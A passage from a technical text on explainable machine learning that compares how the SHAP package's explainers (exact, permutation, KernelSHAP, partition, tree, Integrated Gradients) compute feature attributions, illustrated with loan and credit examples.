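The masker determines how SHAP represents absent features. According to SHAP's documentation, the masker takes an input and a list of features to hide, and returns one or more complete inputs with the hidden features filled in. The package runs the model on these inputs and averages the outputs, so the masker and the model together form the set function.

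Most users pass a table of background rows, as in the code above, and the standard masker takes the hidden features' values from each row. Suppose the background consists of the four kinds of loan applicant and only the explicand's high income is present. The masker returns (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which score 40, 60, 40 and 60. The average is 50, the same value that RBShap gave for income alone.

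The result is an explanation object, which SHAP's *API Reference* describes as "a sliceable set of parallel arrays". One array holds the attributions and another holds the base value, the package's name for the output with no features present. For the loan applicant, the attributions would be 27.5, 7.5 and 0, and the base value would be 25. Slicing the object gives one applicant's attributions, or one feature's attributions for all applicants.

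If the user doesn't name an algorithm, the package chooses one. The documentation describes this setting, `"auto"`, as an attempt to make the best choice for the model and masker, but doesn't give the rule. The user can tell which algorithm the package chose from the type of the explainer object. `shap.Explainer` doesn't offer KernelSHAP by name, so anyone who wants it has to call `shap.KernelExplainer` directly.

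Another default limits the background to 100 rows. If the user supplies more, the standard masker, SHAP's `Independent`, draws 100 at random. A bank that passes 10,000 applicants gets RBShap with a background of only 100 of them. If the applicants had the same mix as the four kinds in the loan example, the average score of the 100 would typically differ from the average for all 10,000 by about 2.6 points, compared with the 35 points that the attributions divide. The user can raise the limit with `max_samples`, but the calculation then takes longer. Since version 0.52.0, the package has logged a message when it draws a smaller sample, according to SHAP's *Release notes*, but the message is at the "info" level, which Python hides by default.

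ModelOriented's R package for KernelSHAP has a different default. If the user supplies no background, it draws 200 rows from the data being explained, provided there are enough. A bank that used this default to explain only its refusals would be comparing each refused applicant with other refused applicants.

SHAP 0.52.0 came out in May 2026, and the newest release, 0.54.1, came out in October. Many of the recent changes affect the software but not the method. For example, the release candidate for version 0.53.0 removed the need for Numba, a library that speeds up Python code. However, version 0.47, from March 2025, changed KernelSHAP's results by altering how many features it credits, so published attributions should include the version number.

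### Exact enumeration

The exact explainer goes through every coalition. SHAP's developers recommend it when fewer than about 15 features differ between the explicand and the background. Features that don't differ add no coalitions to evaluate, because hiding them never changes the input. If a model has 40 features but the applicant differs from a single baseline in only 12, the explainer evaluates 4,096 coalitions instead of about a trillion.

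An older copy of SHAP's code set a default limit of 100,000 evaluations, which is enough for 16 differing features but not for 17. Each evaluation covers all the background rows, so the number of individual model outputs can be much larger.

The explainer also saves work through the order in which it evaluates coalitions. It uses a Gray code, a sequence in which neighbouring entries differ in only one position. For three features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, one such sequence is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notes that changing fewer inputs at a time can reduce the number of model runs. If a step switches income on, the hybrids based on high-income rows stay the same, so their scores can be reused. For the loan example's 8 coalitions and 4 background rows, this reduces the number of model runs from 32 to 18.

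### Sampling orderings

The permutation explainer works from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings. It starts with every feature absent, adds the features in a random order and records how much each one changes the output. It then goes through the same order in reverse. For the loan applicant and the baseline (0, 0, 0), one such cycle might be:

| Order | Income adds | Job adds | Postcode adds |
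|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job, postcode | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Postcode, job, income | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 10 | 0 |

This is the exact BShap answer, although it uses only two of the six orderings. The loan model's only interaction is between income and job, which together add 20 points more than they do separately. Whichever comes later in an ordering gets those 20 points. Reversing the order makes each feature the later one once, so the average splits the points equally. One cycle, meaning an ordering and its reverse, is therefore exact for any model with no interactions among three or more features, as SHAP's documentation notes.

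Interactions among three features need more cycles. For x₁·x₂·x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of ones, the last feature in an order gets the full 1. A single cycle therefore gives ½ to each of the features at the ends of the order and 0 to the middle one, instead of the correct ⅓ each. Ten cycles, the default in the explainer's older interface, give each feature ⅓ on average, with a typical error of about 0.07. Twenty unpaired random orders would take about as much computation and have a typical error of about 0.11, so reversing the orders helps here too.

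In this example, the attributions from a single cycle are ½, 0 and ½. They add up to the correct total of 1, as they would for any order, so you can't tell from the sum whether the package has sampled enough orders.

Each cycle evaluates 2(M + 1) coalitions, so ten cycles with 30 features evaluate 620. With 100 background rows, that requires 62,000 model outputs. The model that needed 30 hours for exact enumeration could produce them in a fraction of a second.

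The package also has a sampling explainer, which extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method. SHAP's developers suggest it as an alternative to KernelSHAP when the background sample is large.

### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the coalitions. The linear model is the explanation model from Lundberg and Lee's theorem. Because it usually can't match the set function on every coalition, KernelSHAP minimises the weighted squared error:

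$$\sum_{S\neq\emptyset,N} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the weight π(S) is the number of coalitions with the same size as S. With four features, the weights are:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
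| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

For the empty and full coalitions, the weight's denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the explanation model must match the set function exactly on both. The base value is therefore v(∅), and the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), as the efficiency axiom requires.

With three features, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of ⅓, and the regression is simple enough to solve by hand. For the loan applicant and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the attributions must add up to 60. Income alone scores 40, so that coalition's error is smallest when income's attribution is 40. Job and postcode together score 0, so that coalition's error is smallest when their attributions add up to 0, which leaves 60 for income. The two errors have equal weight, so the best fit is halfway between, at 50. For the job's attribution, one coalition's error is smallest at 0 and another's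 at 20, which gives 10. For the postcode's, both errors are smallest at 0. The results are 50, 10 and 0, the same as BShap. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the Shapley values for any number of features.

A regression can estimate all the attributions from a sample of the coalitions. With M features, SHAP's KernelSHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions per prediction by default, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. With 30 features, it covers 2,108 out of 1.07 billion, but about a quarter of the total weight in the regression falls on the 60 coalitions in which only one feature is present or only one is absent.

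Pairing samples helps KernelSHAP, as it does the permutation explainer. In the loan regression, each attribution came from a coalition and its complement, the coalition of all the other features. ModelOriented's R package now always samples coalitions in such pairs.

KernelSHAP also has a default setting that can seriously distort the attributions. Since version 0.47, it selects the ten most important features and fits the regression to those alone. Suppose a model adds up 20 features, each of which contributes 1 point to the gap between the explicand and the baseline. The correct attributions are 1 each. With the default setting, ten features get 0 and the 20 points are split among the other ten, which get about 2 each. The attributions still add up correctly, but they violate symmetry, and a zero no longer shows that the model ignores a feature. For models with more than ten features, changing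 the `l1_reg` setting to keep them all avoids this problem.

For a large background, the developers suggest a single reference or a k-means summary, which replaces each cluster of similar rows with a typical point. Both are faster but change the set function. The typical point can also be as inconsistent as the average customer in the previous section.

### Adding features in groups

The partition explainer arranges the features in a hierarchy, usually by how strongly they correlate, and considers only orders in which the members of a group arrive together. It averages over these orders to get attributions known in the package as Owen values. If income and postcode form a group in the loan example, the job can come before or after the pair but not between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

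This protects a group's total from what the model does when correlated features disagree. Suppose the bank adds a rule that subtracts 60 points from anyone with a steady job whose income and postcode don't match. Among the bank's applicants they always match, so nobody's score changes. RBShap's attributions change anyway, because its hybrids include mismatched applicants:

| Attributions | Income | Job | Postcode |
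|---|---|---|---|
| RBShap, original model | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| RBShap, model with the new rule | 30 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Owen values, either model | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The job's attribution falls by two-thirds because of a rule that has never applied to anyone. The Owen values don't change, because their calculation adds the job only when income and postcode are both present or both absent. SHAP's documentation includes this guarantee only for the group's total. Dividing that total between income and postcode still requires applicants with mismatched values for the two features, whose effects happen to cancel out in this example.

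Grouping also reduces the amount of computation. Suppose 64 features form a balanced hierarchy with six levels of splits into halves. When a feature is added, the half that doesn't contain it at each split is either entirely present or entirely absent. That allows only 2⁶ = 64 combinations for each feature, or 4,096 for all of them, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions without grouping. In general, the computation grows with M² instead of 2^M.

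Owen values give zero weight to feature orders that split up a group, so they are among the weighted averages that Fisher described. These averages keep Lundberg and Lee's three properties but can violate symmetry. Two features with the same role in the model can get different Owen values if they belong to different groups. For linear models, grouping makes no difference, because each feature contributes the same amount in every order.

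SHAP's `Partition` masker can group features by correlation, but it still takes replacement values from the background without matching the present features, so it does not compute CES. Grouping changes only the permitted orders. The postcode therefore gets 0 in the loan example, as it does under RBShap, rather than the 13.3 points it gets under CES.

Version 0.48, released in June 2025, added a coalition explainer for groups of features that users define. A bank could use it to group a customer's balance, credit limit and share of credit in use. The new explainer's contributor argued on GitHub that the partition explainer computes Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups within groups. This appears to be right, since Owen's original definition has only one level of groups, but the package's documentation still calls the results Owen values.

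Grouping features is especially useful for images, because a single pixel means little. ShapBPT, a Python package described in a 2026 paper, computes Owen values over a hierarchy of regions that it builds from the image being explained.

### Which setting computes which quantity

Lundberg's SHAP package generally computes Sundararajan and Najmi's BShap when the user passes a single background row, and RBShap when the user passes many.

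| Explainer | Setting | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | One background row | BShap |
| Exact | Many background rows | RBShap |
| Permutation, sampling or kernel | One background row | Estimate of BShap |
| Permutation, sampling or kernel | Many background rows | Estimate of RBShap |
| Partition | Background rows and a hierarchy | Owen values, with absent features filled in as in BShap or RBShap |
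| Linear | Features treated as independent | RBShap |
| Linear | Correlations taken from a covariance matrix | CES, if the features are Gaussian |
| Tree | Background rows | RBShap, or BShap with one row |
| Tree | No background | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| Deep | Background rows | Approximation to RBShap |
| Gradient | Background rows | Integrated Gradients averaged over the background |

None of the model-agnostic explainers computes CES by default, although Lundberg and Lee used CES to define SHAP values. The linear explainer can account for correlations because a linear model's conditional average depends only on the average of each absent feature given the present ones. For Gaussian features, the means and covariance matrix determine these averages. The linear explainer's two settings therefore correspond to the two sets of credits in Chen and colleagues' linear example.

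A programmer can also compute CES by writing a masker, since the masker can be any function that returns filled-in inputs. In the loan example, if only the postcode is present, the function would return only applicants from expensive districts. Finding or generating suitable rows for every coalition is still hard, but the R package shapr does this for the user.

The package's terminology can hide the difference between CES and RBShap. Its documentation says the sampling explainer computes SHAP values "under the assumption of feature independence". Norsk Regnesentral's *understanding shapr* also describes KernelSHAP as assuming independent features, and Aas and colleagues' extension as closer to the "true Shapley values". These descriptions make sense only if the goal is to compute CES, because KernelSHAP doesn't need to assume independence to compute RBShap.

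Leaving out the background also changes what SHAP computes for tree models. The first example in the package's introduction on PyPI passes `shap.Explainer` a tree model and no background rows. SHAP's tree explainer then uses the training counts stored in the trees, so a beginner who copies the example gets path-dependent TreeSHAP. Adding a background table to the call gives RBShap.

### Log odds or probability

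The last choice is the scale of the output being explained. A model that predicts whether a borrower will default can report a probability or its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Borrowers have the same order of risk on both scales, but the order of features by attribution can differ.

Suppose an applicant has a 50% risk of default, which is 0 in log odds, and the background has four rows. The first row differs from the applicant only in having no overdue payments, and its risk is 0.03%, or −8 in log odds. The next two differ only in having a higher income, and their risk is 12%, or −2 in log odds. The fourth is identical to the applicant. On the log-odds scale, overdue payments get 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and income gets (2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1. On the probability scale, overdue payments account for a difference of nearly 50 percentage points in one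 comparison, and income for 38 points in each of two:

| Scale | Overdue payments | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.315 |
| Log odds of the average probability | 0.597 | 0.888 | 1.485 |

The main reason for the high risk is overdue payments on the first scale and income on the second. Log odds stretch the differences between very small probabilities. Raising the risk from 0.03% to 12% adds 6 units of log odds, while raising it from 12% to 50% adds only 2.

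KernelSHAP produces the third line of the table when the model outputs probabilities and `link="logit"` is set. It averages the probabilities of the hybrids and then converts the average to log odds. The attributions are in log odds, but they rank the features in the same order as attributions on the probability scale.

Averaging probabilities before converting them to log odds also creates interactions that weren't in the model. Logistic regression adds up the features' effects in log odds, so with one baseline each feature's attribution doesn't depend on the others. With many background rows, the log odds of the average probability are no longer a sum of separate feature effects. The exact, permutation and partition explainers correct for this by default through the `linearize_link` setting, so their results can differ from KernelSHAP's even when all of them use the logit link.

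The tree explainer's default scale depends on the software used to train the model. The explainer uses log odds for classifiers built with XGBoost, a library for tree models, and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests, so their default attributions are in different units. Setting `model_output="probability"` puts the XGBoost attributions on the probability scale, but this option requires a background sample.

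Log odds suit a technical check of a logistic model, because the model adds up its features on that scale. Probabilities are easier for an applicant to understand, and they don't exaggerate differences between risks that are all close to zero. A lender that must state its principal reasons should choose both the scale and the references in advance, since either choice can change which reason comes first.

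Users can't convert finished attributions from one scale to the other one by one. In the example, the average log odds are −3, and adding the attributions 2 and 1 gives 0, which correctly converts to a probability of 50%. But −3 converts to 4.7%, while the average probability in the background data is 18.5%. To explain probabilities, the user has to rerun the calculation on that scale.

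## Explaining tree models

Explainers that work for any model have to evaluate many coalitions because they can only run the model, but a decision tree's structure can be read directly. A tree consists of tests on single features, such as whether income is above 30,000, and each input follows the branches to a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and boosted ensembles add them up. The SHAP package's tree explainer uses this structure to compute exact Shapley values, even for models with hundreds of features. But its two modes use different set functions, and in one mode the attributions depend on the order in which a tree tests the features.

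### One leaf at a time

By linearity, an ensemble's attributions are the sums of its trees' attributions, and a tree's attributions are the sums of contributions from its leaves. With a single baseline, each leaf's contribution has a simple formula that depends on the tests along the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. If only the explicand's value for a tested feature leads towards the leaf, that feature must be present for a hybrid to get there. If only the baseline's value does, the feature must be absent. If both values do, the test makes no difference, and if neither does, no hybrid reaches the leaf.

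Suppose a leaf's output is c, and a hybrid reaches it only when p particular features are present and q others are absent. The leaf then contributes

$$\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\,c \quad\text{or}\quad -\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}\,c$$

to each feature that must be present or absent, respectively. The first fraction is the share of orderings in which a feature arrives after the other p − 1 required features and before all q forbidden ones, so that its arrival adds c to the output. The second is the share in which a forbidden feature is the first of its kind to arrive after all the required ones, and so removes c.

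The loan model can be written as a tree that tests income first and then, for high earners, whether they have a steady job. Its three leaves hold 0, 40 and 60. For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the contributions are:

| Leaf | Hybrids that reach it | Income | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income absent | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Income present, job absent | 20 | −20 |
| 60 | Both present | 30 | 30 |
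| Total | | 50 | 10 |

The totals are the applicant's BShap attributions. The postcode gets 0 because the tree never tests it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees* that visiting each path once is enough for any tree. With 30 features and 100 trees of depth 6, this means visiting at most 6,400 leaves per baseline instead of evaluating 1.07 billion coalitions.

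### Averaging over background rows

The interventional mode repeats this calculation for every background row and averages the results, which gives RBShap. Its running time per prediction is proportional to the number of trees, leaves per tree and background rows. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) points out that the package's default limit of 100 rows also applies to tree models. Raising the limit to 1,000 would cut the typical error in the loan example's average score from 2.6 points to 0.8.

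The interventional mode uses the tree's structure only to speed up the calculation. Two trees that give the same output for every input therefore get the same attributions against the same background. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, call this property implementation invariance and show that the package's other mode lacks it.

### Using the tree's training counts

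The path-dependent mode doesn't need a background sample. It handles absent features using the number of training rows that reached each node, which a trained tree usually stores. To find the value of a subset, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a node tests a present feature, the algorithm follows the branch for the explicand's value. If a node tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows that reached the node.

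Lundberg and several co-authors introduced this mode first, as a way to estimate CES. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For trees of depth 6, that square is 36, whereas the interventional mode has a factor of at least 100 with a background of the recommended size. (These formulas leave out constants, so they show how the cost grows and don't predict exact times.)

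Since version 0.47, the `feature_perturbation` setting has defaulted to `"auto"`, which chooses between the two modes based on whether the user supplies a background. The previous default was `"interventional"`, although that mode needs a background. Someone who wants RBShap should still set `"interventional"` explicitly as well as supplying a background, because SHAP's developers plan to raise an error when a user requests that mode without one.

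### Two trees for the same function

Suppose a model outputs 1 if features a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 40% of rows are (0, 0), 40% are (1, 1), 10% are (0, 1), and 10% are (1, 0), so the average output is 0.4. The explicand is (1, 1), so its output is 1.

One tree for this model tests a first. Half of the rows have a = 0 and go straight to a leaf that holds 0. The tree tests the other half on b, and 80% of those rows have b = 1. If only a is present, the path-dependent mode follows the a = 1 branch and takes the weighted average of the two leaves below it, which is 0.8. If only b is present, it takes both branches at the first test, with equal weight. One leads to 0 and the other to 1, so the average is 0.5.

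A second tree tests b first and gives the same output for every input. Under the path-dependent mode, its values for a and b are swapped:

| | Path-dependent, a tested first | Path-dependent, b tested first | RBShap | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with none present | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value with a present | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value with b present | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value with both present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
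| Attribution of a | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of b | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two features have the same role in the function, the same value in the explicand and the same frequency in the data. Yet the feature the tree tests first gets three times as much credit as the other. Sampling error can't explain this, because the counts in the example match the true proportions exactly.

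This happens because information passes only down the tree. Once a is known to be 1, the counts below that branch come only from rows with a = 1, so the average reflects the correlation, as in CES. Knowing b doesn't change the weights at a test higher up, so that average doesn't reflect the correlation, as in RBShap. The path-dependent mode therefore agrees with CES for one feature and with RBShap for the other, depending on the order of the tests. This may partly explain why TreeSHAP came no closer to the exact CES values than Kernel SHAP in the simulation by Aas and colleagues.

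In an ensemble, the effect can cancel out. If half of the trees tested a first and half tested b first, the average attributions would be 0.3 each. But training doesn't ensure this balance, and a user can't tell from the attributions whether it holds.

The two trees in the example are mirror images, and a training algorithm might prefer one of them on real data. To address this, Filom and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, designed a less symmetric example. Their function outputs 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, it outputs 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive. Two trees compute this function, one testing x₂ first and the other x₁. Filom and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the two first tests are almost equally good by the measures training algorithms use to choose between them, so a slightly different training sample could change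 the tree.

For the 27% of inputs with x₁ negative and x₂ positive, the output is 1 and the average output is 1.74. Their parameters give these attributions:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| RBShap, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The feature that lowers the prediction more differs between the two trees. A lender that retrained its model could therefore send refused applicants a different main reason, even if every prediction stayed the same. This makes the path-dependent mode a poor choice for explaining refusals.

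### Interactions and the approximate option

The tree explainer can also split each attribution into a main effect and interactions with other features. When the tree tests a first, a's path-dependent attribution of 0.45 consists of a main effect of 0.40 and an interaction share of 0.05. Feature b has a main effect of 0.10 and the same interaction share, so the total interaction is 0.10.

The order of the tests doesn't affect this total, but the choice of set function does. Under RBShap the interaction is 0.4, because the model needs both features to output 1. Under CES it is −0.2, because knowing one feature reveals much of what the other would. The path-dependent value of 0.1 is a mixture of the two and has no clear meaning. When Nadel and Wettenstein compared software in 2025, the SHAP package could not compute interactions with a background sample.

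Setting `approximate=True` replaces the Shapley calculation with an older method by Ando Saabas, which uses only one ordering. It follows the explicand down the tree and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output. If the tree tests a first, the average goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to 1, so a gets 0.4 and b gets 0.2. According to SHAP's documentation, this method gives too much weight to tests lower in the tree and lacks the consistency property.

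### The distribution generated by the tree

Sundararajan and Najmi found it unclear what feature distribution the path-dependent method assumes. In a footnote, they report that Scott Lundberg told them by email that the features implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

The tree that tests a first records how common b = 1 is only among rows with a = 1, where it is 80%. CES gives the same set function as the path-dependent mode under a distribution in which b equals 1 in 80% of all rows, independently of a. In the training data, b equals 1 in only 50% of rows and is strongly correlated with a. The tree that tests b first would need a different distribution, in which a equals 1 in 80% of rows. The phrase can therefore refer to different distributions for two trees trained on the same data.

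For larger trees, the path-dependent mode may not correspond to any distribution. For example, a tree for the model 2a + b, with the same training data, could test a first and then b on both branches. If only a is present, the mode uses an 80% chance of b = 1 when a is 1 and a 20% chance when a is 0. If only b is present, it uses a 50% chance of a = 1 whatever b is. No distribution has both properties, because if a changes the probability of b, b must change the probability of a. Lundberg's phrase is best understood as describing the procedure, since it doesn't identify a population that the explanation refers to.

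Filom and colleagues similarly show that the path-dependent set function differs in general from those of both RBShap and CES, however large the training set is. The path-dependent function matches RBShap's if the features are independent. The loan example doesn't show the difference because its tree tests only income and job, which are independent, so both modes give 27.5, 7.5 and 0.

The training counts can be enough to compute RBShap, depending on the tree's shape. CatBoost, another library for boosted trees, builds symmetric trees, which apply the same test at every point on a level. A symmetric tree for the two-feature model has four leaves, one for each combination of a and b, with 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the training rows. Adding the shares of the two leaves with b = 1 gives 50%, which RBShap uses when only a is present. The counts in the three-leaf tree that tests a first don't give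 this number, because one of its leaves combines (0, 0) with (0, 1).

Filom and colleagues used this to design an algorithm for symmetric trees. It calculates the attributions for every leaf in advance and stores them in a table, so explaining a prediction only requires looking up one leaf in each tree. The results are exact RBShap values with the whole training set as the background, so the user avoids choosing a sample and the error from a small one. However, the same counts don't correct the path-dependent mode, which still gives 0.45 and 0.15 on the four-leaf tree when a is tested first.

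### Faster exact algorithms

Researchers have made both modes much faster. A method from 2026 speeds up the path-dependent mode by replacing the average over orderings with an average over arrival times. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. When a arrives at time p, b is already present with probability p. In the tree that tests a first, only one leaf has a non-zero output. Training rows take the a = 1 branch half of the time and then the b = 1 branch 80% of the time, so the arrival of a adds

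$$(1-0.5)\times(0.8+0.2p)$$

on average. The mean of this expression over all p from 0 to 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is a's path-dependent attribution.

On longer paths, the expression has one such factor for each of the other features, so it is a polynomial in p. Gauss–Legendre quadrature finds the mean of a polynomial from its values at a few chosen points. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always uses eight points, which gives the exact mean for paths that test up to 16 different features. For paths that test more features, the result is approximate, but adding more points brought no practical improvement in the paper's tests on very deep trees. On the same trees, the older TreeSHAP code became numerically unstable beyond a depth of 32, and its attributions no longer added up correctly.

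They compared the two on 12 ensembles built with XGBoost. The new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast on ordinary processors (median 3.84) and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast on graphics processors. The gain was negligible for a small ensemble of shallow trees. For 1,000 images and an ensemble of 1,000 deep trees, the time fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8.

The XGBoost release notes for version 3.3.0 (2026) list the new method as a replacement for the library's TreeSHAP code. SHAP's tree explainer calls XGBoost's code to explain XGBoost models in path-dependent mode, so SHAP users get the faster version by updating XGBoost. But *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which applies quadrature to a wider class of models, notes that the choice of eight points is based on experiments, not a proof. It also warns that in deep trees the product of many small branch shares can become too small for the computer to represent,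 a problem the new method doesn't address.

For the interventional mode, the slowest step used to be comparing every explicand with every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, avoids this by grouping the background rows. At a given leaf, a row affects the calculation only through which tests on the path it passes. A path with six tests has only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of passes and failures, so WOODELF counts how many rows have each pattern and does the calculation once per pattern instead of once per row. The running time then grows with the number of explicands plus the number of background rows, instead of with their product. PLTreeShap achieved the same scaling in 2023, but WOODELF is faster in practice. WOODELF can also run the path-dependent mode by replacing the counted patterns with estimates from the training counts.

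They tested it on a large dataset of network connections, the KDD Cup 1999 data, with an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6. They explained about 3 million rows, using a background of 4.9 million rows for the interventional mode:

| Method | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package | 8 years (estimate) | 51 minutes |
| Best earlier method on an ordinary processor | 44 minutes | 373 seconds |
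| WOODELF on an ordinary processor | 162 seconds | 96 seconds |
| WOODELF on a graphics processor | 16 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The 8-year estimate is for a calculation that nobody would run, because a few thousand background rows would be enough for most purposes. The comparison with PLTreeShap's 44 minutes is more informative. WOODELF is about 16 times as fast as PLTreeShap on the same kind of processor. It can also compute interactions with a background sample, and did so in 262 seconds on this dataset.

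WOODELF is less suitable for very deep trees because part of its computation grows as 3 to the power of the depth, which is 729 for a depth of 6 but about 43 million for a depth of 16. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that PLTreeShap or the SHAP package may be faster for such trees and for small datasets. A later version, *WOODELF-HD* (2026), is designed to make the interventional mode efficient for deep trees.

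On the network data, the interventional mode took only 66 seconds longer than the path-dependent mode for 3 million predictions, so for trees of ordinary depth, speed is no longer a good reason to accept attributions that depend on the order of the tests. The path-dependent mode is still useful to someone who has the trained model but no background data.

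## Explaining neural networks and language models

Most neural networks have a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. The software that trains networks can compute all of these rates in one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, uses these rates to divide a prediction among thousands of pixels without evaluating any coalitions. It adapts the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

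### From small steps to a straight line

IG moves all the features from the baseline to the explicand at the same time, along a straight line. Each feature's attribution is its total change multiplied by its average gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the explicand, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered.

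Suppose a lender's model computes a penalty of (x₁ + x₂)³ from an applicant's debts on two credit cards, in thousands of dollars. The applicant owes 5 on one card and 1 on the other, so the penalty is (5 + 1)³ = 216. The baseline is no debt on either card. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the applicant's debts, the total debt is 6α and the gradient for either card is 3(6α)² = 108α², which averages 36 along the path. Integrated Gradients (IG) therefore attributes 5 × 36 = 180 to the larger debt and 1 × 36 = 36 to the smaller one.

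BShap changes one debt at a time. The larger debt adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, an average of 170. The smaller debt adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, an average of 46. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and values to compare the two methods.

They also show how to get from one method to the other. Cut each feature into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For the two debts, the totals are 180 − 10/m and 36 + 10/m:

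| Steps per feature | Larger debt | Smaller debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (BShap) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Limit (IG) | 180 | 36 |

If each debt changes in a single step, an ordering follows the edges of a rectangle, because it changes one debt fully before starting on the other. If each change is split into 100 steps, a random ordering mixes the steps of the two debts, so both have usually covered about the same fraction of their distance at any point. The orderings are then random walks that stay close to the diagonal, which is IG's path.

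Finer measurements can have the same effect. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict physical quantities, such as airflow, from measurements at any set of points. Halving the spacing between points on a line doubles the number of players, and each player's share shrinks. After scaling the shares to allow for this, they found that the Shapley values for a simple fluid equation approached the Aumann–Shapley values as the grid grew from 32 points to 128.

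### The proportionality axiom

According to Sundararajan and Najmi's Corollary 4.4, IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality, under some technical conditions. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, IG attributes 180 to a debt of 5 and 36 to a debt of 1.

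The credit-card example shows why someone might want this. Suppose the applicant had spread the larger debt over five cards, with 1 on each. By symmetry, BShap would then give each of the six equal debts 36. The attribution to the unchanged card would fall from 46 to 36 because the applicant had arranged the other debts differently, although the model uses only the total. IG would give that card 36 in both cases.

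Like its counterpart for BShap, the corollary leaves out efficiency, and its proof relies on the same faulty reduction to cost-sharing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a corrected version that adds efficiency and non-decreasing positivity to linearity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. It doesn't need symmetry or dummy as separate axioms.

Sundararajan and Najmi also correct the 2017 paper's claim that Integrated Gradients (IG) is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Among methods that follow one path without reversing any feature, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. This doesn't rule out Baseline Shapley (BShap), which averages over many paths.

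Proportionality directly constrains a method only when the model just adds up its features, which few models do. The other axioms extend its consequences to every model. Someone who accepts proportionality for debts in the same currency must therefore also accept IG for features such as income and years in a job, where a proportional share has no obvious meaning.

### When IG and BShap disagree

The bicycle shop from the discussion of BShap's axioms could build min(x₁, x₂) bicycles from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels. Here the baseline is an empty stockroom and the explicand is 5 frames and 1 pair of wheels, enough for one bicycle. IG again gives all the credit to the scarcer part, so the frames get 0 and the wheels get 1, while BShap gives ½ to each.

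Sundararajan and Najmi's preprint of February 2020 gives different BShap attributions for this example, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. These are wrong by the paper's own definition, and would be right only if an absent feature dropped out of the minimum instead of taking its baseline value of zero. The frames alone would then be worth 5 and the wheels alone 1, so the frames would get ½(5 + 0) = 2.5 and the wheels ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the negative number to x₂ lowering the minimum, but BShap can't give a negative attribution here, because adding parts never reduces the number of bicycles. The mistake affects only the example, not the uniqueness results.

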